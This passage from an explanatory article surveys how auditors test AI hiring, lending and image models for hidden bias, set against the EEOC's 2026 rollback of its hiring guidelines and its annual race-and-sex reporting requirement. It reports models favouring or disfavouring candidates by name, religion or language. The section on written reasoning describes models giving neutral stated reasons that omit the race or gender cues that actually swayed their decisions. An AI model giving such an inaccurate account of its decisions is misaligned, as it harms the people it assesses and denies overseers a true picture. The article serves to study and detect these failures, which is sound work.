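A group of former equal employment officials disputes the opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they cite many years of Supreme Court decisions that treat the ban on intentional discrimination and the disparate-impact provisions as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, so the dispute remains unsettled.

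The EEOC rescinded its nearly 50-year-old hiring and promotion guidelines on 8 December 2026, according to *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WGAU. Before the vote, National Law Review noted that the EEOC, in its regulatory agenda, expected the change to take effect in January 2027 without altering how other agencies use the guidelines.

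The commission also voted 2–1 that day to stop requiring employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report the race and sex of their employees each year. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argued that the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity results from discrimination, and push companies towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) notes that the reports were usually not enough to prove discrimination, but were often one of the first things investigators looked at.

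Lucas is right that a disparity does not show what caused it, but that is a reason to investigate further, and investigators need to know where to start. Kotagal gave the example of a waste company that reported employing just one woman among about 50 workers over four years. The EEOC can still demand data during an investigation. The reports would not have been enough to audit hiring software anyway, because they counted employees and not the applicants the software had rejected.

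Employers still have legal reasons to audit their software. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability does not disappear with the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that the statistics used to show disparate impact may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC is prioritising. An employer that adjusts its selection rates by treating applicants differently according to race could therefore face a discrimination claim from the applicants it disadvantages.

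California and Illinois still require annual reports similar to those the EEOC has dropped, according to WGAU. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has also banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI to make them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

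## How can an auditor find out what a model relies on?

An outcome audit can show that a system selects one group less often than another, but not why. To find the cause, an auditor who can submit cases to the system can change part of the input and see whether the decision changes. Examining the model's internal calculations usually requires the developer's cooperation, as does retraining the model, as in Brown and colleagues' shortcut test.

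### Swapping the name on a CV

An auditor can test whether a name affects a decision by submitting the same CV twice with different names. Since only the name changes, a consistent difference in the results must come from the names. Economists have tested human employers this way for more than twenty years.

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) applied the method to three language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. The closer a CV's numbers are to those of a job description, the better the match. They added names associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men to 554 CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10 percent for each job. They then tested whether selection rates differed significantly between the groups for each model and occupation.

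Men's names had the higher selection rate in 14 of the 27 tests, women's names in three, and neither in ten. White-associated names had the higher rate in 85.1 percent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent, although no whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6 percent. The article also states that, compared with white men's names, Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time". This means that Black men's names never had the higher selection rate, not that the models rejected every Black man.

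Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chat models whether to call candidates for 6,006 real US job adverts. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively white name. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *n* the total. Then

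$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The second quantity, which tests whether chance could explain the gap, is 186. If names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time.

| Model | Released | Gap in callbacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
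| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 in favour of Black names (not significant) |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that it results from changes in how developers train models to behave. However, they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test this explanation.

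A model can also change many individual decisions because of a name even when the overall gap is small. Changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 pairs (15 percent). Roughly 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the white-named one, so most of them cancelled out. An auditor should therefore report how many decisions changed as well as the gap.

### Why do hiring tests give different results?

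Wilson and Caliskan's systems only measured how similar two texts were, while Gao and colleagues' chat models made yes-or-no decisions. This difference may explain why the two studies found opposite results, though they also used different names and CVs.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave chat models real CVs and told them not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, the models chose Black and white candidates for interview at almost the same rate. When the prompt also included Meta's name and location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

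When the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language in Meta's description was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. Because the gap depended on the prompt, an employer cannot rely on a test that used a different prompt from its own.

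The answer format an auditor chooses can create an apparent disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of 20 CVs, with details that suggested different ethnic backgrounds, and tested nine models. When the models had to choose between two CVs, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the models mostly picked whichever CV came first. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94 percent of the time. On a 100-point scale, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points.

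Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is a poor measure of how differently the models rate the candidates. But an employer with three interview slots has to break ties, so a tiny preference could still decide who gets an interview. The test should match how the employer will use the scores.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a similar result by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested name changes in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them mattered about as much as the names did. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. In its tests, changes in scores and shortlists were acceptable,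 but changes in rank were borderline. One of the borderline results came from the neutral version of the CVs, so some variation has nothing to do with demographics.

Auditors can measure that variation by submitting the same case repeatedly, but they have to make a fair comparison. Suppose an auditor compares the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the typical difference between two runs of an identical case. Even if the groups differ only by chance, the gap will be about 2.25 times the difference between runs on average, because the range of six random scores tends to be wider than the range of two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *AgentFairBench*, after an earlier draft of their paper had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. With the correction, they found only small effects in hiring, where white men's names scored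 lowest.

### Does a changed name isolate race?

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name can suggest a person's ancestry, class and links to particular institutions as well as their race. When Morla and colleagues checked how models interpreted the names in their study, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but their guesses about social status also varied with race. The researchers therefore attribute any disparity to everything a name conveys, not to race alone.

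A model might also match some names to job descriptions more easily because they are common, whatever race they suggest. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. This makes the test more realistic, but using equally common names would help separate the effect of race from that of frequency.

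Comparing CVs with and without names is useful, but it can mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored named CVs lower than nameless ones, while others scored them higher. One model gave the same CV a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. An auditor who compared only the Black names with the nameless CV would have mistaken the effect of having any name for racial bias.

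Auditors can also signal race without using a name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) keeps the finances in real US mortgage applications fixed and changes the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details from CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university or a mostly white one. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black universities. Universities also differ in prestige, so this signal, like a name, can convey more than race.

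To check whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks edited the calculations inside models whose weights were public. From a separate set of examples, they found the direction *u* in which the internal representation of Black and white people differed most on average. They then moved each representation *v* along that direction to the midpoint *m* between the two groups:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-m\big)\,u$$

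Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. The researchers did the same for gender. The edit typically brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5, including for the alumni groups. This is good evidence that the models had relied on information connected with race. But the researchers had used names to find the direction, so it may also reflect class or familiarity. The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

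Even a perfect test of names would miss other proxies, such as career gaps or postcodes. The pymetrics models used only game results, not names, and still selected some groups more often than others. Removing obvious clues still leaves others. Every CV in Chen and Xiao's study listed only English under languages, yet the models identified the intended background in about three quarters of CVs from descriptions of hobbies and community work. With the subtlest clues, the share ranged from 9 to 69 percent depending on the model.

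### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

An auditor who tests only names will not discover that a model also responds to religion or writing style. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests details that might affect the decision. Another step writes two versions of each case, with and without the detail, and the audited system decides on both. The researchers then apply the same test as Gao and colleagues, but with a stricter threshold because they test many details.

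Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when one sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. In hiring, QwQ-32B showed a 4-point preference for candidates who knew Spanish. The search also found preferences for women and for Black candidates. These match what Karvonen and Marks found, but the findings are not fully independent because both studies used the same set of CVs.

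The method produces candidates for further checking. About a third of the effects it flagged had confidence intervals that included zero. The language model that writes the two versions might also change something else, such as how qualified the applicant seems, a risk Yashwant and colleagues also warn about. An auditor then has to judge whether the factor is inappropriate, since Spanish, for example, may be useful in some jobs.

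Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to find out what it relies on. In the loan cases where mentioning religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the reasoning never cited either as a factor. The model gave plausible, neutral reasons for both decisions. Written reasoning can point to a problem, but race may have affected a decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

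### How do attribution maps work?

With images, an auditor can ask which parts of a picture affected the result. An attribution map gives each region a score for its importance. The simplest way to make one is to cover each region in turn and record how much the prediction changes. A popular method called Grad-CAM uses the network's internal calculations instead:

$$\text{importance}(r)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k a_k\,A_k(r)\Big)$$

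*A*<sub>k</sub>(*r*) is how strongly the network's *k*-th pattern detector responds at location *r*, and *a*<sub>k</sub> is how much the score for the predicted answer rises, on average, when that response increases. The map shows which locations contributed to the score, but not which features at those locations mattered. If it highlights the lower half of a face, the network could be responding to a beard, make-up or a collar.

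People usually inspect these maps one image at a time, and they may not be able to see a sex difference in an X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares maps statistically. It uses three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the protected attribute. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks them by their typical importance to each network. It then measures how well the rankings of the audited network and the attribute network agree, after subtracting whatever the reference ranking can predict.

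Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair. The reference network relies mainly on hair, and the network that predicts sex relies on the lower face. If the audited network relies more on the lower face than the reference network does, OSCAR computes a positive correlation, which suggests a shortcut based on sex.

The researchers tested this on shortcuts they had planted. For the hair task, they used 10,000 celebrity photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. For one type of network, the correlation was about 0.96 on this task and 0.91 for detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays, where they had linked the condition to sex. When they added more counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell and accuracy for the worst group rose. A probe would have missed the change, because it could identify sex from the X-ray network almost as well when the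 training data were balanced (AUC 0.909) as when the shortcut was strongest (0.924).

Achara and colleagues also used the maps to weaken the network's response to suspicious regions. The table shows accuracy for the worst group before and after.

| Task and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
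| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |

The correction worked much better on faces than on X-rays. Hair is in roughly the same place in every cropped photograph, but fluid can appear in different places in an X-ray, and signs of sex may be spread across the whole chest.

### Grouping images by shared shortcut

An average over all the images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (August 2026) adapted OSCAR to make a separate set of maps for each image and sort the maps into eight recurring patterns. They again planted the shortcuts, this time in five datasets. For one pattern in the celebrity photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of these ten images showed men and eight showed blond people, so an auditor could quickly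 guess the cause.

The patterns also helped find errors in new images. The researchers learned the patterns and their error rates from half of the test images, then used them to rank the other half by risk of error. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

The researchers then weakened the regions linked to the shortcut and strengthened those linked to the task. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups on chest X-rays from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points. In a ResNet, the same correction reduced the gap by only 0.1 points. Weakening the shortcut regions alone did not work reliably for tissue slides or skin photographs, perhaps because differences in staining, colour or resolution affect the entire image.

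Auditors can easily read too much into these maps. Each region's score is the product of two numbers, one for each network, that show whether the region ranks higher or lower than expected. Two negative numbers give a positive score, so a region that neither network used much can also look like part of the shortcut. Covering a highlighted region is a useful check, but it produces an unnatural image, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

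### Can an explanation reveal an unknown shortcut?

An auditor can use OSCAR only if they already suspect a particular attribute. Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in the harder case, where the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on planted signals and examined three kinds of explanation, including attribution maps. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on a signal when it did not.

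Combining many explanations may work better than reading them one by one. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained networks to recognise five sounds. In some training sets, the target sound always came with another one, such as applause with laughter. The researchers found the fragments of each clip that most affected the prediction and had six audio models describe them. They then used a language model to look for ideas that recurred across 30 clips, and kept those that at least three of the six audio models supported.

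Four of the five networks had learned a shortcut, and the method clearly identified three of these shortcuts without being told what they were. For birdsong with wind, it gave only the vague phrase "continuous sound", though a person could have worked out the rest by listening to the clips. It did not falsely report a shortcut in the fifth network. But it described some applause as an explosion and a small dog as sneezing, so a person still has to check the descriptions. Laughter and speech are also easy to put into words, unlike a blurred background or a faint difference between scanners.

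### Slice discovery

A model may also fail a group that the records do not identify, such as patients who have not yet had a chest drain. Slice discovery methods, such as Domino and GEORGE, look for these groups by clustering cases with similar internal representations and checking which clusters contain unusually many errors. An auditor then looks at the cases in a cluster to work out what they have in common. Domino can also suggest a description in words.

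Some of these clusters will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and an auditor divides 1,000 cases into 20 clusters of 50. Even if every cluster has the same true error rate, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will have an observed error rate of 20 percent or more. The problem is worse if the method uses the errors to form the clusters, because it then tends to group mistakes together. The auditor should define a cluster using one set of cases and measure its error rate on another.

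How often a discovered group is real depends on the method and the strength of the pattern. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested a related clustering method called HBAC on simulated data from two groups. HBAC raised no false alarms when there was no shortcut. It detected every shortcut that shifted some of the features by at least 0.8 standard deviations, half of those with a shift of 0.5, and none with a shift of 0.2. Real images are messier than simulated data, so these rates may not hold for them.

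Even when a cluster of errors is real, the auditor still has to find out what causes it. The model might make more errors on patients without drains because it relies on drains, or because those patients' disease is at an earlier stage and harder to see. The auditor can distinguish these explanations with another form of input test, editing a drain into or out of the same image.

### Do different methods agree?

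ShortKit-ML is free software that brings together more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, including probes, clustering and fairness measures. Its developers hoped that agreement between methods would be more reliable than any single result. They compared 13 of the methods on chest X-rays, using several networks from other developers.

The methods often disagreed. In simulations with 12 of them, three reported a shortcut even when the data contained none, and four never reported one, however strong it was. The developers found no false alarms when they required at least seven of the 12 methods to report a shortcut. Because three always did and four never did, this rule effectively required four of the other five to report one.

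The table shows how many methods detected sex or race in the X-ray networks. The ranges cover different networks.

| X-rays and attribute | All 13 methods | Without the three that always say yes |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 |
| CheXpert, race | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 | 2–3 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 5 | 2 of 10 |

Probes detected sex but not race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race in a way too complicated for simple probes to detect. That is doubtful, because Kim and colleagues' probes identified race with an AUC of 0.83 on X-rays from the same Boston hospital. The difference may instead come from the detection thresholds, the much smaller sample or the grouping of all non-white patients together. The thresholds seem crude, since within each network every method gave the same result for age as for race.

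Agreement is also less informative when methods share the same weakness. Most of the 13 look for information about a patient's group in the network's internal representation, so even unanimous agreement would mainly show that the network encodes this information, not that it relies on it. Cajas and colleagues accept this and describe a positive result as a reason to investigate further. An auditor would learn more by combining methods that can fail for different reasons, such as a clustering method to find a suspicious group and an input test to check the suspected cause.

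| Method | Access needed | Failure it can find | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a name or other detail | Ability to submit cases | Decisions that depend on that detail | Other proxies for the same group |
| Automated search for influential details | Ability to submit many cases | Reliance on details nobody suspected | Unintended changes to the case |
| OSCAR | The network, group labels and balanced training data | Reliance on image regions linked to a known attribute | Shortcuts linked to attributes nobody thought to test |
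| Slice discovery | Internal representations and correct answers | High error rates in unnamed groups | The cause of the errors |
| Probing | Internal representations and group labels | Encoding of a protected attribute | Whether predictions depend on it |
| Editing internal representations | The model's weights | Dependence on the edited information | Other information removed with it |
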